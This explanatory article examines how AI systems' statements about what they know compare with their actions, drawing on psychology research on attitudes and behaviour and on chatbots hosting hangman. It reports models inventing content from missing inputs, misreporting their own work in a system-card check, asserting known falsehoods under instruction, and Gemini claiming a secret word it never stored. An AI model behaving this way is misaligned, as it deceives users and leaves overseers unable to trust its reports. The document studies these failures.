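# Consistency between what AI systems say they know and what they then do

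## What a mismatch between report and action is

A report-action mismatch occurs when a system's behavior conflicts with what an observer would expect from its own statement about what it knows. Both people and language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce these mismatches. In a constructed example, a user asks an assistant to summarize "the attached report" but forgets to attach it. The assistant replies that the message contains no file. The user misses this and writes back "just the main points, then", and the assistant lists four: revenue rose by 8%, Asian sales were strong, costs remain a worry, and the board advises caution. The assistant correctly reported that there was no file, but then made up all four points.

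Developers already test for the invention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one such test. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. The test uses two sets of 500 prompts. One set calls for tools that the model does not have, such as a database connection. The other refers to absent attachments or contains placeholders that nobody filled in. Mythos Preview did not invent anything on 84.8% of the prompts about tools. But that score doesn't measure whether the model had correctly stated that nothing was there just before inventing something, which is the part of the example that needs explaining.

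The assistant's first reply is a self-report of knowledge, meaning a system's statement about whether it has, or can reliably produce, a piece of information. To judge whether such a report is correct, an observer needs evidence of what the system had that is independent of both the report and the later answer. If a file had arrived, and the assistant had denied it and then summarized it accurately, the error would be in the report. The right check depends on what is missing: an input nobody supplied, a choice the system never stored, a fact it does not reliably know, or an answer that does not exist.

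### Four kinds of missing information

Researchers can check whether a model is describing an input that nobody supplied by looking at a log of what reached it. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) applies this check to a deployed assistant that searches for flights payable with points, comparing the table rows the assistant displayed with the rows its search had delivered. Of 1,275 turns, 1,245 contained only delivered rows. In 25 others, the model garbled real rows, for instance by changing the flight code BR62 to BR68. In the remaining five, the table the user had asked about had never arrived, and the model produced small tables of placeholder flights such as UA123 and JL789. Someone reading only the chat could not have told the garbled rows from the invented ones.

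An experimenter can also deliberately leave out the information a question asks for. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave models a social-media post showing 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text, and then asked what people were saying. Any concrete answer is invented, so nobody has to judge how plausible it sounds.

Unstored choices arise in games, such as when a model is asked to think of a number from 1 to 100 and keep it secret. The model may well answer that it has one in mind. In an ordinary chat, the model works at each turn from the text of the conversation so far and any hidden notes that the software feeds back to it. If no number appears in either, the model has no record of one. An observer can then replay the conversation many times from the point just after the model claimed to have chosen. If the model reveals 37 in one replay and 62 in another, nothing had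 fixed the number.

Knowing a fact is a matter of degree, since a model may get the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study of models predicting what they know, had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, sampling from its own probabilities. They took the share of correct answers as the true probability that the model knows the answer. Sorting questions into known and unknown still requires a cutoff, which they usually set at one half. The measure can also overstate what a model knows. A model that picks integers at random will be right about three times in four when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100.

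Researchers can also make a question impossible for anyone to answer by deleting information it depends on. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) copied math and science problems and cut everything before the final question, including the facts needed to solve them. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses grade-school problems in pairs, one complete and one lacking a single variable. The pairing helps because a model that solves the complete version has shown that it can handle the topic and the arithmetic.

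Published benchmarks often draw these distinctions differently. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions by six reasons for not answering: nobody knows, the premise is false, the information is stale, the matter is subjective, the context lacks details, or the user's intent is unclear. They class a question about an event after the model's training as stale, although it has an answer that the model lacks. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) is closer to the division used here because it separates uncertainty in the question or data from uncertainty due to the model's own ignorance.

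### Counting agreement and disagreement

Suppose an observer asks a model whether it knows the answer to each of 100 questions, then asks it each question in a new conversation. The model can answer or abstain, which means declining or saying that it cannot answer. The counts below are made up.

| | Answers | Abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I don't know" | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Says "I know" | 57 | 3 | 60 |
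| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Report and action agree in 10 + 57 = 67 cases, so overall agreement is 67%. But the model still answered in 30 of the 40 cases (75%) where it reported ignorance.

Neither figure can be inferred from the other. A model that abstained on all 40 questions it had disclaimed, but answered only 27 of the 60 it had claimed to know, would also score 67% for overall agreement. Its reports of ignorance would predict its behavior perfectly, and all its mismatches would come from declining to answer questions it had claimed to know. A model that says "I don't know" to only 4 of 100 questions, answers 3 of those 4 anyway, and answers 95 of the other 96 has an overall agreement of 96%, but it fails to act on 75% of its reports of ignorance. Its overall agreement is high because it claimed to know the answers to most of the questions and answered nearly all of those.

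Chance inflates agreement as well. The model in the table answers 87% of all questions. If its choice to answer were unrelated to its reports, it would answer about 52 of the 60 and abstain on about 5 of the 40, for an agreement of 57%. The observed 67% is only ten points higher. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the surplus over chance by the largest surplus possible. Here it is (0.67 − 0.574) / (1 − 0.574), or about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The correction also matters for the graders in such studies. Two of the automated judges that Usman used on prose answers agreed 93% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.61.

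Kirichenko and colleagues report recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. If the model's own reports determine which questions call for abstention, the table gives a recall of 10 out of 40 and a precision of 10 out of 13. Kirichenko and colleagues instead classify questions by how they were constructed, so their recall measures whether models abstain when they should, not whether they follow their own reports. Their figures also depend on a language model that labels each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. A 12% error rate on the table above would mean 12 mislabeled responses, nearly as many as the 13 abstentions.

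The table also doesn't show whether the answers were correct. If 24 of the 30 answers that followed "I don't know" are correct, most of those reports understated what the system knew. If only 2 are correct, the reports were mostly accurate, and we need to explain why the system answered anyway.

### Confidence and calibration

In many experiments, models give a number instead of a yes or no. A model's stated confidence is the probability of being right that it gives in words. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely are right. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the ten gaps. A group with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 60%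 has a gap of 0.3.

A model can be well calibrated even when its confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right on 70% of questions and attaches 70% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the errors. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average of (p − c)², where p is the confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.21, while one that gave 100% to each right answer and 0% to each wrong one would score 0. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

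Answering conflicts with an AI system's stated confidence when that confidence is below the decision threshold, above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining. Low confidence alone does not create a mismatch, because when errors carry no penalty, even a 20% chance of being right makes answering worthwhile.

Kadavath and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, measured confidence in two ways. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, predicted from the question alone. To obtain it, the researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it on the results of the model's 30 attempts at each question. These predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poor on other kinds of task.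 They also changed with the contents of the conversation, as they would need to in a system that should notice a missing file. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had used only questions without added text.

It is less clear how much of this is about the model itself, since a predictor could do well by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size but different training data on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that it alone could answer, as self-knowledge would predict, but the differences were small (46% against 41% for one model, 48% against 41% for the other). P(IK) also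 comes from a trained add-on rather than a statement by the model, so it does not count as a self-report in the sense used here. And when the researchers replaced one choice in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

### Probes, directions and steering

Other methods also avoid relying on what the model says. As a model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from these numbers. For example, they might record activations for 500 questions that have answers and 500 that don't, then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. They then test the probe on questions they didn't use for fitting. Latent knowledge is information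 that can be read from activations in this way, whether or not the output expresses it. However, *Line of Sight* (2025) points out that probes can pick up features that have no effect on the output.

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which a property, such as "this has no answer", varies. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes some methods that use a single pair of contrasting prompts and others that use many pairs.

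Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) writes this as x + αd, where x is the activation, d is the direction and α is the steering strength. If adding the direction for "this has no answer" makes the model abstain more often, and subtracting it makes the model answer, then the direction influences behavior. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats steering as one of the most direct ways to tell a cause from a mere correlate.

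### What could explain a mismatch

At least seven explanations are possible for a case like the missing file, and more than one can hold at once. The least worrying is that the model made a reasonable guess. In another part of Usman's experiment, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about a customer whose phone call nobody had transcribed. In 20 of 20 trials it entered a sentiment, such as "frustrated". It never invented a customer quote, and wrote instead that none was available. The tickets included details such as high priority and three earlier contacts, so a clerk who had to pick one word might well pick the same one, though Usman counts every sentiment as a fabrication. A reasonable guess is a less plausible explanation for a revenue figure from a file that never arrived.

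The question and the action may also fail to correspond. Correspondence of measures is the degree to which a question and a behavior concern the same action, object, context and time. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose about the post that had no visible replies, it declined to characterize the reaction in 98% of trials. Given a form with a required sentiment field, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. When the form allowed "insufficient evidence", it invented nothing. The post was the same throughout, but describing a reaction to a reader and completing a valid record for a computer program are different acts. The form with the required field did not make invention unavoidable, since Anthropic's smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the format by refusing to fill it in all 40 times.

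The denial may be a stock phrase. Statements that an AI cannot open files are common, and an assistant that repeats one by habit will sometimes be right by luck. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that answers to questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behavior as well as answers to the same questions about the model itself. An observer can test for a stock phrase by attaching the file and seeing whether the assistant still says it can't open files.

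A mismatch can also come from pretence within a task. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), models played people who, according to their instructions, had never heard of certain real items. In 96 questions to each of two models, the personas never claimed to know an item. Yet they rated favorable real items higher than the matched twins used for comparison, though neither model showed a clear difference for unfavorable items. The denials followed from the role, but they were false as statements about the models' own knowledge.

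Perhaps the model detects the absence, but this does not affect which action it chooses. Kirichenko and colleagues' 2025 results are consistent with this. The reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often expressed uncertainty in those steps and then gave a definite final answer. These models are old, and the written steps may not reflect what produces an answer. Probes and steering allow a more direct test.

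A report of ignorance can also be wrong because the system had partial information. People with a name on the tip of their tongue often know its first letter. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) looked for such states in 14 models. The number of such states that the models reported ranged from 4 to 1,468, while a count based on their behavior ranged from 132 to 521, so the reports were a poor measure of partial information. When partial information explains the mismatch, the later answer should be right more often than a blind guess would be.

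Deception requires more than any of these. The model would have to recognize that the file is missing and write the summary to make the user believe otherwise. Developers classify similar cases differently, so their labels don't settle whether a case is deception. PC Gamer reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a slide on deception rates included a test called "CharXiv missing image". Anthropic classifies content invented from missing inputs as hallucination. Under the heading "Lying about its own work", Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated check for training episodes where the model's final account contradicts what it did. The check flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on tasks shared with earlier models, but it will have missed some cases because Anthropic built it to catch only clear-cut ones. It detects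 contradictions, which could come from careless summaries as well as lies. The same document contains stronger evidence of knowing falsehood. When Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that told it to assert claims it knew to be false.

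## When people's stated attitudes fail to predict what they do

Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied mismatches between what people say and what they do. Most of this work compares behavior with attitudes, meaning favorable or unfavorable evaluations of something, so the statements are rarely claims about what a person knows. Still, as with AI systems, a person can be called inconsistent only if the same person answered the question and took the action, and both concerned the same thing.

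### LaPiere's journey

In the late 1920s Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, asked people in France and England how they felt about non-white guests and then looked at hotel policies. More hotels in England had policies against such guests, as the answers had led him to expect. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides on LaPiere from Goethe University Frankfurt, points out that a policy is itself a verbal response, so this compared words only with other words. LaPiere was able to observe behavior around 1930, while traveling with a young Chinese student and the student's wife. They stopped at the best hotel in a small town known for its prejudice against Asians, and the clerk gave them rooms without hesitation. Two months later LaPiere telephoned to ask whether the hotel would take an important Chinese gentleman, and the hotel said no.

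Over the next two years, LaPiere drove about 10,000 miles around the United States with the couple, without telling them that he was keeping a record. At the time, US law restricted Chinese immigration and barred Chinese people from owning land. They went to 67 hotels, auto camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafes, and only one of the 251 places turned them away. It was a rather shabby auto camp, whose owner peered into their car at dusk and said, using a slur, that he didn't take Japanese people. LaPiere thought the staff at 72 of the restaurants and cafes treated them with more than ordinary consideration.

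Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to the establishment and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 250 places he wrote to, 128 replied. Of these, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. To check whether the visits had influenced the answers, he also collected 128 replies from places the couple had never visited. Of those, 113 said no, 14 were unsure and one said yes, so the visits seem to have made little difference.

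About half of the places never replied, and their owners may have been more welcoming than those who did. The discrepancy would remain even if all of them would have answered "yes", because 118 of the 250 places (47%) had served a Chinese couple and then said they would not.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that psychologists have commonly misread LaPiere as trying to show that attitudes have nothing to do with behavior. LaPiere considered an attitude a tendency to act, and he found a gap between that tendency and the answers people gave on a questionnaire. He wrote that such an answer might indicate what a person would do, "but there is no assurance that it will". Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, agrees and goes further. He calls the puzzle of how attitudes relate to behavior nonsense, because attitudes can be observed only through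 behavior and answering a question is behavior. That dismissal seems hasty, since anyone who uses questionnaires to forecast what people will do still needs to know how often the forecast fails.

### Who answered, and about whom

The biggest flaw in the study is that LaPiere probably questioned different people from the ones he had watched. Managers and owners answered letters, while clerks and waitresses dealt with the guests. Grasmick, Acock and Finley (1983) build an explanation on this in *Attitude Behavior Consistency and the Concept of Power*. A manager reading the letter could expect plenty of other customers, so he had nothing to lose by turning away hypothetical Chinese guests. A waitress who refused an actual couple risked a scene and perhaps her job. On this account, the managers acted on their prejudice and the waitresses suppressed theirs, and no single person needs to have said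 one thing and done another. But Grasmick and colleagues assume that the waitresses were prejudiced, which LaPiere never asked them about.

The owners also had to imagine "members of the Chinese race", at a time when strong stereotypes about Chinese immigrants were common, while the staff had met two well-dressed, charming people who spoke unaccented English and smiled a great deal, usually with a white professor. LaPiere's presence can't explain everything, because staff served the couple 31 times when he was not there. A change in attitudes between visit and letter probably doesn't explain the gap either, because six months is a short time for so many owners to turn against Chinese guests.

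Firmin (2010), in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, considers the study impossible to replicate today. Neither the couple nor the staff had consented to it, and since 1964 federal law has forbidden American hotels and restaurants to turn guests away because of their race. Bernard Kutner, Carol Wilkins and Penny Yarrow published a near replication in 1952. Two white women went into 11 restaurants in a suburb in the northeastern United States, and a Black woman joined them at the table. All 11 restaurants served them. The researchers then wrote to each restaurant to reserve a table for a group that included Black guests, and none had replied after 17 days. When they telephoned, five managers reluctantly accepted the reservation and the rest did not. Ten of the 11 accepted a reservation in a later call that didn't mention race.

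That study has the same weakness as LaPiere's, since the managers who answered the telephone were not the waiters who served the guests. But it rules out the possibility that LaPiere's result depended on one especially charming couple. It also shows that people can refuse without plainly saying "no", and leaving a letter unanswered is an even easier way to do so.

### Campbell's thresholds

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that most reported conflicts between words and deeds, including LaPiere's, were only apparent, and called them "pseudoinconsistency". He said researchers had overlooked that words and deeds have different thresholds. Telling a polite couple in the lobby to leave takes much more prejudice than writing "no" to a stranger, because the person doing it must break the rules of courtesy and put up with a scene.

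As a made-up example, if prejudice runs from 0 to 100, an owner might refuse by letter at 20 or above but refuse in person only at 80 or above. An owner whose prejudice falls between the two thresholds would then refuse by letter but not in person, and the same is true for any numbers as long as the in-person threshold is higher.

| Answer to the letter | Treatment in person | Prejudice required | Consistent? |
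|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Serves | Below 20 | Yes |
| Refuses | Serves | 20 to 79 | Yes |
| Refuses | Refuses | 80 or more | Yes |
| Accepts | Refuses | Below 20 and also 80 or more | No |

Only an owner who promised to accept Chinese guests and then turned them away would be inconsistent. The 118 places that served the couple and later wrote "no" belong in the second row.

Campbell's argument shows only that LaPiere's results could be consistent, and the results can't establish whether they were. LaPiere wrote to 250 of the 251 places, apparently leaving out the auto camp that had refused him. If every place he wrote to had served the couple, none could have been in the last row, whatever its owner replied. A test of consistency needs people who vary in both what they say and what they do.

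Campbell's second example comes closer to one. Ralph Minard, who studied coal miners in West Virginia, estimated in 1952 that about 20% of the white miners were friendly to Black colleagues both in the mine and in town, and about 20% were friendly in neither place. The other 60% were friendly in the mine but not in town. Being friendly in town, where neighbors were watching, was harder, and Minard described no group of miners who were friendly in town but not in the mine. This time the inconsistent pattern could have appeared and did not, although Minard's percentages were estimates and not a count of individual miners.

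The rule behind the table predates Campbell's use of it. In a Guttman scale, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, anyone who performs a demanding act also performs all the less demanding ones. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, illustrate it with environmentalists. A person who gives up meat for the sake of the environment should also be recycling cardboard, while plenty of people who recycle cardboard will go on eating meat. Real people break such a strict rule now and then, so Kaiser and Wilson use the Rasch model, which replaces it with probabilities:

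P = 1 / (1 + e^(c − a))

Here a is the strength of a person's attitude, c is the difficulty of the act, and P is the probability that the person performs it. When a and c are equal, P is one half. If a is 0 for a typical owner, a difficulty of −2.5 for refusing by letter gives a 92% chance of refusal, and a difficulty of 5.5 for refusing in person gives 0.4%, close to LaPiere's rates of 118 in 128 and one in 251. But the gap of 8 between the two difficulties means that the odds of refusal were about 3,000 times higher by letter. Some of that gap surely comes from differences in who answered and which guests they had in mind, rather than from the difficulty of refusing someone in person.

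A more basic objection is that the argument can become circular. If a researcher infers an owner's level of prejudice from the fact that he wrote "no" and served the couple, that level of prejudice can't then explain why he did both. Campbell saw this problem himself. Kaiser and Wilson's remedy is to estimate the attitude from one set of responses and use it to predict another. They used what voters said they thought and felt about the candidates in the 1984 US presidential election to predict which candidate the voters intended to choose, and later reported having chosen. They describe the prediction as substantial, though a reported vote is still something a person says. Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel (2018) gave 787 people five attitude scales and found that all five measured a single attribute. That fits Campbell's idea of one disposition behind many responses, but agreement among different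 kinds of verbal answer is weaker support for it than agreement between answers and actions.

Researchers also need to measure the difficulty of each act separately, because it changes over time. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's slides, research since the 1980s has found nearly the reverse of LaPiere's pattern. Many white people say they have no prejudice against other races, yet landlords discriminate against applicants with Arab or Black names. In 1934 that would have been the one inconsistent row of the table. Today, admitting to prejudice may be harder than ignoring an email from a prospective tenant, which would make the pattern consistent. A researcher who ranks the acts by difficulty after seeing the results can make any pattern look consistent.

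### How well attitudes predict behavior on average

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies that had measured both attitudes and behavior. The correlations between them rarely exceeded .30 and averaged about .15, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. If half of a group favors an action and half takes it, a forecast based on attitudes would be right for about 58% of people with a correlation of .15, compared with 50% with no correlation. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or slightly related to behavior than closely related to it.

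In 1937, Stephen Corey measured his students' attitudes toward cheating. He then let them grade their own tests, which he had already secretly graded. The correlation between their attitudes and the points they dishonestly gave themselves was .02, one of the lowest found.

Other reviews of the same kind of evidence were less pessimistic. Schuman and Johnson (1976), in *Attitudes and behavior*, found that most studies showed a positive relation between attitudes and behavior, large enough to be real but too small for a questionnaire to replace watching what people do. A year later Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, traced much of the variation in results to how closely the measures of attitude and behavior corresponded. They found strong relations only when the question and the behavior matched on at least the action and its target, meaning the object of the action.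 LaPiere's letter did badly by this standard because it named the action but referred to a whole ethnic group instead of the two people who had arrived.

In 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed that the wording of an attitude question strongly affects how well the answers predict behavior. They asked married women about their attitudes at four levels of detail and recorded whether the women used oral contraceptives over the next two years. Attitudes toward birth control in general correlated .08 with use. The correlation was .32 for attitudes toward oral contraceptives, .53 for attitudes toward using them, and .57 for attitudes toward using them during the next two years. Nearly all of the increase came from naming the pill and then the act of taking it, which agrees with Ajzen and Fishbein's emphasis on target and action.

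This precision makes the results harder to interpret. A woman who already takes the pill will probably approve of taking it and continue to do so, so her habit could explain both her answer and her later behavior. And the closer a question comes to "will you do this?", the more it measures an intention and the less it reveals about attitudes in general. LaPiere's letter also asked about future conduct, yet it predicted poorly, so asking about an intention doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction when the guest and the person answering differ from those in the actual encounter.

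Later reviews found stronger relations than Wicker had. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of .38. In the example of the evenly divided group, that would make the forecast right for 69% of people. He also found that attitudes predicted behavior better when people were certain of them, recalled them easily, or had direct experience of the thing in question. In 2005 David Wallace and his colleagues combined 797 studies. The average correlation was .41 for behaviors of ordinary difficulty under ordinary social pressure, and .30 for harder behaviors under stronger pressure. Campbell would have expected this, since people with very different attitudes end up doing the same thing when pressure is strong enough.

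Kraus's findings leave it unclear what causes what. People who have exercised for years have firm attitudes toward exercise and also exercise, but the firmness may contribute nothing. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, avoided this problem by including only studies in which people formed an attitude toward something new to them, so that neither old habits nor old opinions could influence the result. These studies had 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants. Attitudes predicted later behavior better when they came to mind easily, which happened more when people had tried the thing themselves or had stated their attitude often. Attitudes also predicted behavior better when they stayed the same between the question and the action. That was more likely if people were confident, had relied on information relevant to the action, and had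 considered only one side.

The last of these findings means that predictable behavior isn't evidence of a well-founded opinion. Someone who has heard only the arguments for a vaccine may act more predictably than someone who has weighed both sides, because they won't later think of reasons against it.

An attitude also has to come to mind at the right moment. Shalom Schwartz measured how readily 118 male college students noticed how their actions affected other people, and how readily they felt responsible for those effects. The correlation between the students' moral norms and their behavior was .02 among those lowest on both measures and .58 among those highest on both. The groups were small, so neither figure is precise. The students with the low correlation did have norms, but they seem not to have applied them to the situation in front of them.

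### Changing what people intend

Correlations don't show whether changing what people say would change what they do. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran collected 47 experimental tests in which a treatment, such as a persuasive message, had changed people's intentions. On average, the treated groups differed from the untreated groups by 0.66 standard deviations in their intentions and 0.36 in their behavior. So intentions appear to affect behavior, but behavior changed only around half as much as intentions did. The effect on behavior was smaller where people had little control over the behavior or where circumstances favored habit. The treatments might also have affected behavior by some route other than intentions, in which case the effect of intentions is even smaller.

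Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn found in a 2013 review that people fail to act on an intention to exercise more often than they exercise without intending to. They combined ten studies of physical activity, with 3,899 participants. Of these participants, 42% intended to be active and were, 36% intended to be active but were not, 21% did not intend to be active and were not, and 2% were active without intending to be (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Intention and behavior disagreed for 38% of participants. Of those who intended to be active, 46% were not, while only about 9% of those who did not intend to be active were active anyway.

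Campbell's thresholds predict this lopsidedness, because forming an intention to exercise is easier than going for a run. Unlike LaPiere's letters, these studies could have found many people in the inconsistent group, those who do the hard thing without the easy one, but they found few. The lopsidedness also makes "I'm not going to exercise" more informative than "I'm going to exercise", since the first is usually true and the second is true only slightly more than half the time.

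### Reporting what one knows

People's statements about what they know can match their behavior much more closely. In 1996 the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith had people answer every question on a general-knowledge test and rate how likely each answer was to be right. The participants then took the same test again, but this time they could skip questions, and they received a bonus for each right answer and paid a penalty for each wrong one.

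Koriat and Goldsmith measured the link between confidence and answering with a statistic called gamma. It is based on every pair of answers in which a person volunteered one and withheld the other, excluding ties in confidence. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the volunteered answer had the higher confidence, minus the share in which it had the lower. It averaged above .90, which means that people volunteered the answer they were surer of in at least 95% of the pairs, on average.

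Participants also responded to the stakes. When the penalty equals the bonus, the decision threshold is 50%. When the penalty is ten times the bonus, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who is 70% sure should therefore answer under the first rule but not the second. With the higher penalty, participants volunteered fewer answers, and a larger share of those answers were right.

This relation is much tighter than anything in the research on attitudes because the same person rated and answered the same question, minutes apart, in the same room, so correspondence was about as high as it can get. Participants may also have remembered their ratings and tried to act consistently with them, which would make the link look stronger than it is in ordinary life. The link is also between confidence and answering, not between confidence and truth. In another experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith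 included misleading questions, for which many people are sure of a wrong answer (such as Sydney for the capital of Australia). People still followed their confidence, and being allowed to skip those questions did much less to reduce their errors.

People have less reason to hold back in surveys, since a wrong answer has no consequences. George Bishop and his colleagues made use of this in a study of Cincinnati-area residents published in 1980. Interviewers asked whether respondents agreed that the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the matter, or had thought about it, the share fell to roughly a tenth or less.

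Bishop's team assigned the versions of the question at random, so the groups should have been equally ignorant. About a quarter of the public would therefore say they had no opinion if an interviewer asked whether they had one, but would give one if the interviewer skipped that question. This is an inference about the group, since nobody in the study both denied having an opinion and gave one.

Some of the respondents may have been sincere, but their opinions were about something other than the act named in the question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran similar experiments at about the same time with real but very obscure bills, such as the Monetary Control Bill. About 30% of people gave an opinion when "don't know" was not explicitly offered as an option, and about 10% did when it was. Many seemed to guess from its name what the bill might do, and to judge that. Someone who takes "monetary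 control" to mean fighting inflation, and favors fighting inflation, has made a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar bill. People also normally assume that an interviewer is asking about something that exists.

Some of the pressure comes from what people have already said about themselves. Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith repeated the experiment in Britain in 2010, again with fictitious issues. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. The effect of interest was stronger when interviewers asked about it first. Having just claimed to follow politics, people apparently found it harder to admit that they had never heard of a bill, so their self-report changed the behavior that an observer might have used to check it.

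### What does the person believe?

Even when one person on one occasion says one thing and does another, and neither the wording nor the difficulty of acting explains the mismatch, it isn't obvious which of the two reveals what the person believes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discussed such cases in a 2010 paper on acting contrary to professed beliefs. His best-known example is Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely concludes that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a Black student says something clever, and she expects less of Black students on the first day of class.

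Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react, feel and speak in the ways typical of someone who believes it. In his view, Juliet is not lying, but her conclusion doesn't settle what she believes, because she has only some of these dispositions. He therefore says she is in between believing and not believing that the races are equal, much as a person can be in between bald and not bald. Once an observer has described how she argues, how she grades and what surprises her, he thinks there is no further fact about what she "really" believes.

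Another of his characters, Ben, has learned that a bridge on his way to work is closed, and he knows another route. The next morning he drives toward the bridge as usual, even though he would have said it was closed if someone had asked him at breakfast.

Tamar Gendler gave a competing answer in two papers of 2008. She holds that people in such cases keep their belief and also have what she named an alief, an automatic, habitual response that ties together how a thing appears, how it feels and what to do about it. Visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it. They still tremble, because the sight of the drop sets off fear and an urge to get back. In an example from her own life, Gendler had left her wallet at home before a trip and borrowed cash from a friend. While counting the cash, she found herself rummaging in her bag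 for the wallet to put it in. On her account, she never stopped believing that the wallet was at home, but the cash in her hand set off a habit that the belief did not control.

Gendler and Schwitzgebel disagree about what belief is for. Gendler thinks a belief should change when a person learns something, and reading the engineer's report does not change the visitor's fear. Schwitzgebel looks at how a person thinks and acts over a lifetime. If Juliet treats Black students as less intelligent for thirty years, he thinks it is far too generous to say she believes in equality because of what she concludes at her desk. His approach can also handle a single slip, since someone who looks for a missing wallet once still has nearly all the dispositions of a person who knows where it is.

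Eric Mandelbaum objected in 2013 that Gendler's aliefs may not be a separate kind of state. If an alief amounts to a thought, such as that this place is dangerous, it looks like an ordinary belief that conflicts with another one. If it's only an association between a sight and a feeling, it is hard to see how it could produce behavior as organized as searching a bag. Schwitzgebel avoids positing a new mental state, but "in between" only describes Juliet and doesn't explain why her dispositions conflict.

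Whether a reminder helps distinguishes some of these cases. If a passenger says "isn't the bridge closed?", Ben will groan and turn around, which shows that he still knew about the closure but it hadn't come to mind, just as the norms of Schwartz's students seem to have failed to come to mind. Telling the visitor on the walkway that the glass is safe won't stop her knees from shaking, because she already has that in mind.

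## A secret word that is stored nowhere: hangman and number games

Reminding Ben about the bridge works because he already has the information, but a chatbot hosting hangman may have no word to be reminded of. The host is supposed to choose a secret word, show a blank for each letter, and say whether the letters the player guesses are in it. Chatbots readily agree to host and say they have a word.

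### Three short games

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) played short games of hangman with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025 and published them in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In each game, they asked the chatbot to host, asked whether the word contained an A, and then paused the game to ask whether the chatbot could see the word anywhere in the conversation. Gemini's game is the easiest to follow because the interface displayed a summary of the reasoning Gemini 3 wrote before each reply.

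In the first summary, Gemini settled on "GALAXY". It told the user that it had a word in mind and showed six blanks. When the user asked about the letter A, the second summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE" and described Gemini as making sure not to change it. Gemini replied that there was no A, although "GALAXY" has two. After the user paused the game and asked for complete honesty, Gemini answered that the word was nowhere in the conversation and that it forgets whatever it doesn't write there. It offered to restart with a code for checking the word later, or to continue with a word such as "RHYTHM" or "SYSTEM" that it would now mentally "lock in".

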